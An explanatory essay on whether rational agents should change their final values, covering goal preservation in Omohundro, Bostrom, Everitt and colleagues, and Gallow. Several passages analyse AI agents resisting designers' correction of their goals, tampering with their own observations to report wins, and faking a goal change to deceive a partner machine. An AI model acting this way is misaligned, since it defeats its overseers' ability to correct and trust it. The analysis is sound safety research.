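# Should a rational agent ever change its values, and would it still be the same agent if it did?

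## What is the question, and what counts as a change of values?

Whether a rational agent should ever change its values is a question for decision theory, which studies how beliefs and preferences together bear on choice, and for the philosophy of practical reason, which studies reasons for acting and for having aims. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions based on what it believes and wants. The usual example is a person, though writers on artificial intelligence also use machines. Many theorists hold that a fully rational agent would never choose to change what it ultimately values, because the change looks like a loss when judged by its present values. A further question is whether an agent whose values did change would still be the same agent.

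People sometimes conflate the two questions. A commenter on an internet forum about rationality reasoned that if a rational entity should never change its values, then any entity whose values differ from mine seems in some sense not to be my "natural successor", even if it remembers being me. (The comment also says that this entity "shares all my values", but the commenter presumably meant "memories", since the entity's values are supposed to differ.) By contrast, the commenter felt that several uploads, copies of a person's mind that run on computers, would still belong with the original even if they had different experiences and came to disagree with that person on concrete issues. The commenter called this just an intuition and did not know whether it could be made rigorous.

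The remark contains a claim about rationality, that an agent should not change its values, and a claim about identity, that an agent with changed values is not a successor. The identity claim follows from the rationality claim only with a further premise, perhaps that a rational agent cannot turn into anything it would rationally refuse to become. That looks doubtful as a general principle. A pianist would rationally refuse to go deaf, but if she went deaf anyway, nobody would conclude that she had ceased to exist. Values may differ from hearing in this respect, but then rational refusal is not enough to support the inference, and its defender has to say what is special about values. The identity claim also doesn't depend on the rationality claim, since someone could believe both that a religious conversion ends one self and begins another and that it is sometimes rational to convert.

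A rule of rational choice covers fewer changes than a claim about identity, because it governs only those an agent can bring about or prevent. Values also shift through brain injury, long marriages, drugs and gradual drift, and a perfectly rational agent might undergo any of these without choosing it. The identity claim covers those changes too.

### Final values and utility functions

A *final value*, often called a "terminal value" or "final goal", is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something an agent values only because it helps to bring about something else. In his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, gives the example of someone who wants to give penicillin to a sick sister. The sister's life is the final value and the penicillin is an instrumental one, because the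 same person would fight just as hard to keep penicillin away from her if they expected it to kill her.

Yudkowsky first tries defining terminal values as those that are desirable without conditioning on other consequences, but he points out the flaw himself. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her sibling would grieve and withhold the drug. Her life can still be a terminal value without overriding everything else, provided we assign value to whole outcomes and not to their parts one at a time. "Sister alive, Earth intact" ranks very high, while "Sister alive, Earth destroyed" ranks very low even though her being alive still counts in its favour.

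A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Actions seldom guarantee an outcome, so decision theorists rank them by *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and add up the results. In symbols,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where *a* is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. The standard theory counts an agent as rational when it picks the action with the highest total.

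Suppose a woman has one dose of penicillin and two patients, her sister and a stranger. Each has a 40 per cent chance of recovery without the drug and a 90 per cent chance with it. She values both recoveries for their own sake, her sister's at 10 and the stranger's at 4, and if both recover, the values add. The top row of the table shows her initial position. In the middle row, she has learned that the drug does nothing against her sister's infection. In the bottom row, she has come to care much less about her sister, whose recovery she now values at 2, though she has learned nothing new about medicine.

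| | Dose to the sister | Dose to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 = 10.6 | 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.9 = 7.6 |
| After a change of belief | 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.4 = 5.6 | 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.9 = 7.6 |
| After a change of final value | 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.4 | 2 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.4 |

At the start she treats her sister. In the other two rows she treats the stranger, and a bystander would see the same act in both. Her utility function has changed only in the bottom row. In the middle row her final values are the same, but the drug has lost its instrumental value for her sister because a probability changed.

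An agent's utilities can change without its values changing. Doubling every utility, or adding seven to each, leaves every comparison between actions the same. Someone who came to care half as much about everything would make the same choices and have the same values in the sense that matters to decision theory, however different they felt.

An agent's final values also need not be about feelings. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky considers a philosopher who claims that everyone is ultimately selfish, so that a mother who helps her son wants only the happiness of believing that he is well. The natural reply is that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and she would not be there to enjoy the belief. The dispute matters here because if everyone ultimately valued only their own contentment, someone who dropped one cause and took up its opposite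 would only have found a new means to the same end, and hardly anyone would ever have changed a final value.

Yudkowsky notes that the simple theory flattens sequences of acts into single "actions". This simplification matters here because changing one's values has its main effects through later choices, which one will make with a different utility function. To model the decision, we have to include those later choices and specify which utility function scores them.

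### Changes that look like changes of value

The forum discussion included a harder case than the woman with the penicillin. Participants considered a medieval villager who would burn cats for entertainment, and argued over what it would mean for people like him to start caring about animals' welfare. If such a villager began to treat animals kindly, several different things might have happened to him.

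He might have learned that cats feel pain much as he does. He had always objected to pointless suffering but had not believed that the burning caused any. Or perhaps better entertainment reached the village. The burning had only ever been a means to a lively evening, and he cares no more about cats than he did before. Or he had always thought that one should be merciful to the weak, had never asked himself whether cats are among the weak, and now decides that they are. Or he has come to care about animals for their own sake, and nothing he has learned would have led him to this given his old values. The last case is a change of final value, but the new belief in the first case and the new entertainment in the second are not.

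The story about mercy is harder to classify. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so it can't be vague, but the villager's idea of mercy may not have settled whether cats count. We can represent a vague value as a family of utility functions that agree on the clear cases and differ on the rest. Deciding that cats count then means discarding some members of the family, which is more than learning a fact but less than replacing one's values. Something similar happens when people revise their picture of what they care about. A person who once thought of human beings as immortal souls, and now thinks of them as collections of atoms, usually still cares about them under the new description.

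We can think of an agent's values as a rule that determines what to do given any set of beliefs. Learning changes the beliefs that go into the rule, while a change of final values changes the rule itself. This picture depends on keeping beliefs and utilities separate. Some people instead use "utility function" to mean the most compact description of what an agent's acts imply it values, so a new belief can change the utility function just by changing how the agent acts. On that usage, it would be absurd to claim that rational agents keep their utility functions, because they could not then act on what they learn.

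Giving up a pursuit need not be a change of values either. A man might want above all to travel back in time and ride a dinosaur. He studies physics to build a time machine and discovers that nobody can. He may still rank the worlds in which he rides the dinosaur above all others, but the ranking no longer affects what he does, because no action open to him raises the probability of those worlds above zero.

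Observers cannot directly see whether an agent's beliefs or its values changed, because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities and choices reveal only the result. The problem is quite general when the utility of a thing can depend on the circumstances in which one gets it. If we halve the probability of one set of circumstances, double every utility within it, and adjust the other circumstances to match, the new beliefs and values predict exactly the same choices as the old ones. Further evidence can narrow the possibilities. If the woman with the penicillin also has one blanket and gives it to her sister, then she probably still cares about her sister more and has changed her mind only about the drug. But that inference assumes that her values are fairly simple and stable, and their stability is part of what is in question.

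A better test is to ask whether the villager would have stopped burning cats if he had believed at the time what he believes now. If so, the change looks like a change of belief. But the test can fail, because information can change people without giving them a reason based on what they already care about. Learning in detail what the cat feels might shock the villager into a concern he never had before, and in that case he would have stopped because his values had changed.

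When someone seems to have given up a final value, one can always reply that it was never final and that a deeper value had guided them all along. This reply needs evidence in each case. Otherwise, "nobody rational changes their final values" becomes true by definition and gives no guidance on how to act. One participant in the forum discussion raised this problem with an example. If cruelty followed by kindness is evidence of a concern for animals that circumstances had masked, is kindness followed by cruelty evidence of a masked lack of concern? Another participant answered that it could be either, and that one would have to examine the circumstances, which seems right.

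### The same agent, or only a similar one

*Numerical identity* is the relation of being one and the same thing. It differs from similarity. Two new coins may be impossible to tell apart but are still two coins, and an oak is the same tree as the sapling it grew from even though it looks nothing like it. Everyday speech blurs this distinction. When a family says that a man came back from the war a different person, they normally mean that he has changed a great deal, not that someone else came home.

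Identity is also all or nothing, whereas a thing can be similar to many others in different degrees. If A is identical to both B and C, then B and C are identical to each other. Two uploads that have branched and live separate lives are not identical to each other, so on the usual understanding they cannot both be identical to the person they came from. Yet the forum commenter counted all the branching uploads as belonging with the original, so "natural successor" can hardly have meant numerical identity.

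An *altered successor* is a later agent that has an earlier agent's memories but different final values. The woman in the bottom row of the table is an example. She remembers growing up with her sister and loving her, and can still explain why she would once have given her sister the dose without hesitation, but she no longer cares in that way. Philosophers who tie personal identity to memory have an obvious reason to say that she is the same woman. Someone with the commenter's intuition will feel that something is missing that the memories do not make up for.

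A *legitimate successor* is a later agent with a rightful claim to an earlier agent's place. The claim may be about identity, that the later agent is numerically the same individual as the earlier one. It may instead be about self-interest. People dread their own toothache tomorrow in a way that they do not dread a stranger's, and the question is whether the earlier agent has reason to anticipate what will happen to the altered successor in that way. Or the claim may be about authority, such as whether the later agent may spend the earlier one's savings, release other people from promises they made to the earlier agent, or cancel instructions the earlier agent left.

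Being the same individual as someone is different from holding that person's rights or having the authority to revoke their decisions. An heir takes over a dead woman's house and the debts owed to her without becoming her. A man with advanced dementia may be the same individual who signed a medical directive ten years earlier, and the pain he is about to feel may be exactly what the signer feared, but his family and doctors can still disagree about whether he now has the authority to revoke the directive.

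## Why would a rational agent refuse to change its values?

The usual answer is that an agent's present values give it a reason to keep them. Its future actions will depend on the values it has then, and actions guided by other values will probably do less for what it cares about now. So an agent that decides by its present values will refuse to change them. This *preservation argument* comes mostly from writers on artificial intelligence, some of whom call keeping one's final values "goal-content integrity". They took it up because a program with access to its own code could deliberately pick a new set of final values and adopt them at once, which people can hardly do at all.

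### The argument step by step

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost every advanced goal-seeking system would protect its utility function from modification. His argument is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper. He starts with a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, regardless of what the goal is or how the system works inside. Some of the actions open to it change the system itself, and these matter more than most because they affect everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm makes it better at its task forever, but even a slight change to its goal may make it act badly forever, as judged by the goal it has now. The system will therefore examine any change to itself carefully and reject those that would alter its goal. It will also want to state its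 goal explicitly, so that its later versions, which will modify themselves too, know what to preserve.

In Omohundro's example, an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then not only stop collecting books but also put all its abilities to work against its former goal. An agent can have reason to refuse less drastic changes too. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later page from his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system and imagines someone altering a chess-playing robot so that it also plays checkers. Playing checkers would take time away from chess, so a robot that values only chess has a reason to refuse the change.

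Omohundro argues that a rational agent will have a utility function to protect, because an agent without one wastes its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, paying for each trip without ending up better off by their own lights. An agent that can inspect itself will want to remove such faults. That seems right, but removing the fault means changing a preference, and an agent with circular preferences has no single ranking by which to judge the change. The argument that an agent will preserve its values therefore applies only once those values are coherent enough to rank its possible futures.

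In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, which gives it an instrumental reason now to prevent them from changing. An agent can have this reason without being attached to its values or caring about keeping them as an end in itself. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower might sometimes resist. He points out that people don't normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most of them have good reason to. Similarly, a robot that wants only to play chess will protect that goal because it will play more chess in the future if it still wants to.

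Bostrom's argument covers only final goals. A chess robot that abandons its usual opening after losing with it has changed only how it tries to win, so the argument doesn't apply to that change.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill. In the version in *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an article in Arbital's online collection of explanations, the pill would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered. If he knows what the pill does, he expects that if he took it, he would want to murder people and would do so. More people would die, which he regards as bad, so he refuses.

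The Gandhi example is persuasive partly for a reason the argument doesn't use. We imagine Gandhi recoiling from becoming a man who wants to kill, whether or not anybody dies. To separate this reason from his concern about murders, suppose he is alone on an island nobody will ever visit. The pill would then lead to no murders, so a Gandhi who cared only about whether people get murdered wouldn't object to taking it. If we think he would still refuse, we are assuming he has another final value, about his own character. The Arbital entry also describes a purer case, a machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. It refuses to stop pursuing paperclips only because there would then be fewer of them.

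Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. He would be pleased with the murders after taking it, but he judges them by the values he has beforehand. This is *current-value evaluation*, which means judging a future by the values one has now, even if one's values will have changed by then. *Future-value evaluation* means judging a future by the values one will have when it arrives. If Gandhi used future-value evaluation, he might well take the pill, because in a violent century a desire for murder is satisfied more often than a desire for peace.

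### A formal version

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* to find out when it holds. In their model, the agent acts, then observes the environment's response, and this repeats. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. The agent has beliefs about how likely each observation is, given the history and its latest action. It also has a utility function, which gives the history a score between 0 and 1 at every step. Later scores count for less because the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The total therefore can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

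The unusual feature is that every action has two parts:

aₜ = (world action, uₜ₊₁).

One part of each action affects the world, for example by moving a knight. The other part selects the utility function the agent will use to choose its next action. If it selects the function it already has, its utility function stays the same. The agent can adopt any of the available utility functions at any time without using any resources, which no real agent can do. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate this power, because an agent that does no harm when it is completely free to rewrite itself should also do no harm when it has less freedom. They also study agents that rewrite their *policy*, the rule that picks their actions, without changing their utility function, and most of the results also apply to these agents.

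Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug also lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it will submit that command depends on how it values the future, and they compare three ways it could do this. In what follows, hₖ is the history up to the end of step k.

A *hedonistic* agent maximises the expected value of

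u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

Future-value evaluation scores each step with the utility function that the agent selects at that step. The agent only has to aim at being satisfied later, by whatever standard it will have then, and doesn't have to feel any pleasure.

An *ignorant* agent maximises the expected value of

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

The agent judges everything by its current utility function, but it predicts the future as if it would always follow its current policy.

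A *realistic* agent maximises the same sum and correctly predicts its own future behaviour. If it expects to have a different utility function tomorrow, it expects to act on that function then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use current-value evaluation, so they differ only in what they take into account about how they will behave.

Suppose a paperclip maker must decide whether to keep its goal before a single production run. If it keeps the goal, it will make 100 clips. If it switches to a goal that is satisfied whatever happens, it will have no reason to make more, so it will produce only the 5 clips already in the press. Its current utility is the number of clips divided by 200, the most the factory could produce. The new utility function gives every outcome a 1. Because there is only one run, we can ignore discounting.

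| | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice | Clips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100/200 = 0.5 | 1 | Switch | 5 |
| Ignorant | 100/200 = 0.5 | 100/200 = 0.5 | Either | 100 or 5 |
| Realistic | 100/200 = 0.5 | 5/200 = 0.025 | Keep | 100 |

Of the three clip makers, only the realistic one has a reason to refuse. The hedonistic one switches because it prefers complete satisfaction with anything at all to half-satisfaction with clips. The ignorant one is indifferent because it expects to make 100 clips whether or not it switches. If it does switch, that forecast will turn out to be wrong, but by then it will no longer care about clips.

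### What Everitt and colleagues prove

For hedonistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy does better than adopting the always-satisfied utility function at every step. Such an agent scores 1 at each step, so its total is 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum. It gets this total whatever it does in the world, so the chess program can play any moves. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the switch will affect its later actions. After the switch, the chess program's score can fall only if somebody restores its old utility function.

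An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how it modifies itself at some step. It forecasts the same future whichever modification it makes, so the modification does not affect its choice. The agent may therefore ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. An agent can know what self-modification does and still be ignorant in this sense, if it leaves that knowledge out when it ranks its options. A man makes the same mistake if he knows that a drug is addictive but plans his life as though he could stop whenever he liked.

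The preservation argument corresponds to the theorem about realistic agents. If an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic valuation, then at every later step, whatever it has observed, its act will be as good by its *original* utility function as the act its original policy would have chosen. To see why, suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and is about to select a new policy that would do worse than the original one after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so selecting the new policy lowers its expected utility. But then selecting it wasn't optimal, which contradicts what we supposed. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

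Everitt and colleagues also assume what they call modification-independence. The agent's utility function scores only what happens in the world, not whether the agent has changed itself. The environment responds only to the agent's acts, so nobody in the model can reward or punish the agent for its values. The assumption excludes several exceptions that Bostrom allows, such as adopting a new goal so that others will trust the agent to keep a bargain. But it also means that the agent refuses harmful changes without any built-in aversion to change.

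Everitt and colleagues concede that it is nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what such agents maximise. But their theorem does more than restate this. In *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proved that an agent able to modify itself has an optimal policy that never does so. Other optimal policies might still modify the agent, and ruling them out required assuming that the agent changes itself only when it strictly gains by it. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that, however a realistic agent chooses between equally good options, it makes only changes that are harmless by its original values. They also prove that an optimal policy exists, which Hibbard assumed. And they point out that his result is true of ignorant agents too. The ignorant clip maker has an optimal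 policy of keeping its goal, but it also has an equally good policy of abandoning it.

However, a harmless change can still be a change of values. Suppose the clip maker could replace its goal with pleasing the factory's owner, who will never want anything except as many clips as possible. It would then do exactly the same things in every situation it will ever meet, but its final values may no longer be the same. Both options score 0.5 by the realistic valuation, so the theorem allows the switch. Everitt and colleagues prove only that a realistic agent won't modify itself in ways that make its conduct worse by its original standard, although they conclude more broadly that it "will not self-modify".

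The theorem also doesn't rule out a realistic agent interfering with its own observations. The chess program might leave its utility function alone and rewrite the chessboard software so that the software always reports a win. The theorem doesn't show that the original values were worth keeping, either. If the designers specified the utility function badly and try to correct it, the agent has a reason to resist them.

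### Do most possible values favour their own preservation?

Omohundro and Bostrom make a claim about nearly all goals, so nobody can check it one example at a time. Bostrom repeated the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An essay on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the rule behind it, which is that anything likely to improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, whatever those goals are and in a wide range of environments, is likely to be a subgoal of all agents.

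In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that a rational agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Similarly, keeping its values may be useful to an agent without being worth what the agent would have to give up. What a rational agent would do depends on its actual options.

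Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. He represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, and he supposes that the numbers are set by chance. They are independent of one another, have the same expected value, and are each as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. Sia does whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that if she faces a single choice between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either one. Any bias towards preserving her values therefore has to come from the choices she will make later.

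So he gives her a decision in two stages. She first keeps or changes her desires, then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will choose *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about the prizes. Half the time she prefers *a*, and changing her desires makes no difference. The other half of the time she prefers *b*, and she does better to keep her desires, because they will lead her to choose *b*. So keeping her desires never leaves her worse off.

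But Sia might also care about whether her desires have changed. Then getting *a* with her old desires and getting *a* with new ones are different outcomes, each with its own random number. If she changes her desires, she gets *a* with new desires, but if she keeps them, she gets whichever she prefers of *a* and *b* with her old desires. The higher of two random numbers usually beats a third one, so Sia is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires.

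Gallow gives no general figure for the strength of this bias. In the simplest case, where all three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so Sia keeps her desires two times out of three. By the same reasoning, if she had ten prizes to choose from instead of two, she would keep them ten times out of eleven. The bias therefore depends a great deal on how much she still has to decide.

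One objection is that the model makes Sia's desires too disorderly. In a third of cases in the simplest version, she would rather have *a* with new desires than either prize with her old ones, so she values having changed for its own sake. Few agents are like that. Someone who wants a house by the sea will usually want it about as much whether or not her taste in music changes. If we make Sia more like her, so that she values *a* nearly the same with old desires as with new ones, she keeps her desires about three times out of four, and when she prefers to change them, it is only by a tiny margin. When the difference reaches zero, we return to the version in which she cares only about the prizes and changing can never be better. That version resembles modification-independence in the theorem about realistic agents. In both cases, an agent loses nothing by its own standards if it keeps its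 values.

Gallow's finding is a bias towards keeping values, which is weaker than a requirement. A single rational agent that changed its values would refute a requirement, but a bias concerns the proportion of possible agents that would keep theirs, so it allows exceptions. When Sia's desires favour changing them, she makes no mistake by doing so, because she is maximising her expected utility, just as she is when she keeps them. Gallow describes, for example, an agent with two buttons whose goal is best served by pressing the one that changes that goal. He also declines to say how often different kinds of decisions come up, so we can't infer from his result how likely a rational agent is to preserve its values over a lifetime. He thinks the mechanism applies to many other decisions, which seems plausible because an agent's later choices usually depend on its later values.

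If an agent would be making a mistake by deliberately changing its values, that is only because the change would poorly serve the ends it still has when it decides. Whether it is irrational to simply give up an end is a separate question.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument for preserving values assumes that an agent should judge the future by its current values, but the theorems don't show that rationality requires this. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function, so the realistic agent naturally does best, even though the hedonistic agent does perfectly by its own measure.

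A better defence of judging a change in values by the agent's current values comes from what a utility function is. It ranks whole outcomes, including those in which the agent's values have changed. If Gandhi gave any weight to the satisfaction he would take in murder after taking the pill, his present ranking would already reflect it. Letting his later ranking decide instead would mean choosing by something other than what he values now.

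Future-value evaluation also depends on how we scale each utility function. The hedonistic clip maker switches because 1 is more than 0.5, but we got 0.5 by dividing 100 clips by the factory's limit of 200. If the limit had been 100, keeping the goal would also have scored 1 and the agent would have been indifferent, even though its present values would have been the same. To compare how well two different sets of values are satisfied, we need a common scale, and a utility function doesn't supply one. Perhaps pleasure could supply one for agents that feel it.

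Human planning doesn't fit neatly with the view that agents judge possible futures by their current values. A student who doesn't care about comfort may still save for old age because she expects to want it then. One could reply that she must already care about getting what she will want later. That is often true, but it needs evidence in each case, as does the reply that an abandoned value was never final.

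The argument also requires foresight, because Gandhi has to know what the pill does. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and say the next step is to relax that assumption. But people often can't tell which of their choices will change them. A man may take a job for the salary and find ten years later that he cares about rank for its own sake. If he never suspected this might happen, the preservation argument gave him no reason to turn the job down.

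If he did suspect it, the strength of his reason depended on the probability. A realistic agent will risk its values when the odds are good enough. Suppose an upgrade would raise the clip maker's output from 100 clips to 110 but might also corrupt its goal, in which case it would make only 5. With a 10 per cent risk of corruption, the upgraded machine would make 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 5 = 99.5 clips on average, so the clip maker should refuse. With a 9 per cent risk, the average is 100.55, so it should accept.

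The agent has to foresee how it will act, and its actions will follow its values only if nothing else has settled them in advance. Gallow notes that an agent might be able to bind its future self to a plan, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. If the clip maker could lock its press into making 100 clips before switching goals, it would lose nothing by switching and would have no reason to refuse.

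Lastly, the agent's values have to concern the future. Bostrom's discussion of these instrumental reasons starts with an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. A violinist who ultimately cared only about playing well tonight would have no reason to mind what she valued tomorrow. Most agents fall between her and an agent that cares equally about all times, and the discount factor, γ, measures where. Suppose that the clip maker makes 100 clips every day and would make only 5 a day from tomorrow if it lost its goal. Losing those 95 clips a day would matter as much to it as losing 95 × γ/(1 − γ) clips today. That comes to 855 clips if γ is 0.9, but only about 11 if γ is 0.1. With the lower γ, a clip maker that had to sacrifice 12 clips today to protect its goal would let itself lose the goal instead.

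## When would an agent's own values tell it to change them?

A clip maker that gives up its goal because protecting it would mean making 12 fewer clips today is still acting on that goal. So the preservation argument, even if sound, shows only that a rational agent has a reason to keep its final values. Other reasons that come from the same values can outweigh it, so the agent could still change them.

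Even when nothing threatens a value, keeping it can take more resources than it is worth. Bostrom points out that an agent has to store and process its utility function, so it may do better to delete a part that will probably never make a difference. Suppose the clip maker's goal includes a clause about platinum clips, and storing that clause means making one fewer clip. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clip maker will ever find platinum, in which case the clause would lead it to choices worth 500 extra clips by its present standard. The clause is worth only half a clip on average, so the clip maker deletes it.

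### When others respond to what an agent values

Other exceptions arise because people can often tell what someone values and treat them accordingly. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise, so the kidnapper can't rely on it. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him. It would also work if the victim came to care about the kidnapper's freedom and the kidnapper could see that he did.

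Derek Parfit took up Schelling's idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family anyway so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out and may as well flee. Parfit's drug stops the man from acting rationally on his values, which isn't quite the same as changing them. But a drug that made him stop caring about his children for an hour would protect them in the same way, and he would have reason to take it because he loves them.

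An agent's own values can also tell it to change them as part of a bargain. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of two machines with general intelligence that can rewrite their own goals. One wants only paperclips and the other wants only thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks.

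Suppose the clip maker would make 40 clips on its own. If the two machines pooled their wire and shared a goal, they would make 60 clips and 60 tacks. The clip maker could also pretend to adopt the shared goal and then turn most of the pooled wire into clips.

| What the clip maker does | What the tack maker does | Clips made |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal and promises to share | Keeps its wire to itself | 40 |
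| Visibly adopts the shared goal | Adopts it too and pools its wire | 60 |
| Pretends, and the tack maker believes it | Pools its wire | 100 |
| Pretends, and the tack maker finds out | Fights | 20 |

The last column counts only clips, so it measures success by the old goal. If pretending is impossible, replacing that goal serves it better than keeping it, because the agent gets 60 clips instead of 40.

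The clip maker couldn't get the same 60 clips by keeping its goal and behaving as if it had the shared one. Once the tack maker had handed over its wire, a machine whose only goal was still clips would do best to use the wire for clips. The tack maker can foresee this, so it will cooperate only if it can see that the clip maker's goal itself has changed.

An agent does better by only pretending to change its values if the risk of discovery is low enough. If the tack maker finds out with probability p, the clip maker can expect 100(1 − p) + 20p clips, which is more than 60 whenever p is below one half. As Miller and colleagues observe, an agent that changes its goal to influence others would do even better by fooling them into believing it had, so the others will look for evidence that is hard to fake. A real change is worth making only if others can see enough of the agent's values to distinguish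 it from a fake one.

Even then, the clip maker may not need to change its values. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that people do better if they are disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, even when they could gain by cheating, provided that others can tell fairly reliably who has it. Someone who acquires this disposition changes how they pursue their goals but can keep the same goals. If the clip maker could show that it had such a disposition, it could join the alliance and go on valuing only clips. It would need to change its final value only if its partners would trust that change more than a disposition, a contract or a hostage.

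Bostrom describes a case in which an agent might have reason to change its goal even if nobody inspects that goal. Some decision theorists think an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. If such an agent believes that many agents elsewhere reason as it does, it might become altruistic towards them, because that would be evidence that they will do the same. But Bostrom notes that the agent could get an equivalent result without adopting the altruistic goal, by acting at each moment as if it had it.

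A visible change of values can also backfire. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave if it knows the castle is strong, destroy the castle if it knows it is weak, and only raid the fields if it can't tell. In this example, the defender loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the defender is willing to lie, its announcements carry no information and it loses 10 every time. If it has visibly made itself unable to lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so an attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The defender then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average, which is worse than if it had stayed willing to lie.

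In the strangest example, an agent that wants more paperclips, of any colour, expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. It therefore gives itself an intense hatred of green paperclips that they can see. The enemies make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal well.

Sometimes other people care what an agent values. Bostrom lists this separately from signalling because it need not involve a bargain. A daughter whose father longs for her to love the family farm might make herself love it, if she could, because she wants him to be happy.

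### Values about one's own values

Gandhi on his uninhabited island would refuse the murder pill only if he cared about his own character. The same kind of concern can give an agent a reason to change its values. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his addiction. The addict has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and not to take it. He also has a *second-order desire*, a desire about his desires, because he wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. This gives him a reason to take a pill that would end the craving.

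Many addicts want to stop because the drug is ruining their health, and they would take the pill as a means to better health. To isolate the second-order desire, suppose the drug is free and harmless, but the addict still can't bear to be someone who craves it. He then wants to lose the craving as an end in itself.

It is less clear that he would be giving up a final value. On Frankfurt's account, the addict sides with the desire to abstain and experiences the craving as a force that isn't his own. If only the desires he sides with count as his values, the pill removes an obstacle without changing his values. If everything he wants for its own sake counts, the pill does remove one of them. A utility function doesn't settle the matter, because it gives a single ranking of outcomes without distinguishing the desires he sides with from those he doesn't.

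Bostrom avoids this difficulty with the example of someone who has the final goal of becoming the type of person who is motivated by compassion. Suppose a ruthless trader has this goal and also endorses his love of money. He expects compassion to cost him profits that he values at 30, but he values being compassionate at 50. By his present ranking he should change, even though he will care less about money afterwards and has never regarded his love of it as alien to him.

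An agent's desires about its own desires don't favour change in general. Their effect depends on whether the agent already has the values it wants to have. Gandhi does, so these desires would strengthen his reason to stay as he is.

### When the act that serves a goal also replaces it

Gallow imagines that Sia, his superintelligent agent, repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Her only goal now is to press the left button as many times as possible. But pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button as many times as possible, and pressing the right button changes her goal back.

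If she gets ten presses and always presses the button she wants at the time, she will alternate and press the left one five times. To keep her present goal throughout, she would have to press the right button every time, and so would never press the left one, which is all she cares about. Five left presses is the most she can achieve, given that her later choices will follow whatever goal she has then. Her goal changes because the act she values happens to change it, not because anyone is watching her or because she has views about what her goals should be.

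The case is artificial, but parenthood may sometimes resemble it. Bostrom notes that people who decide to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children when they decide. He suggests that some of them may want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, which would be a value about values. Others may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which necessarily come with a change in their goals, as in Sia's case.

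### Goals that give no reason to resist change

An agent might also have a goal that gives it no reason to resist when someone else wants to change that goal. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into one like this. Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if the prospect of an update through an approved channel, including a shutdown, never affects which actions are best for an agent with that goal.

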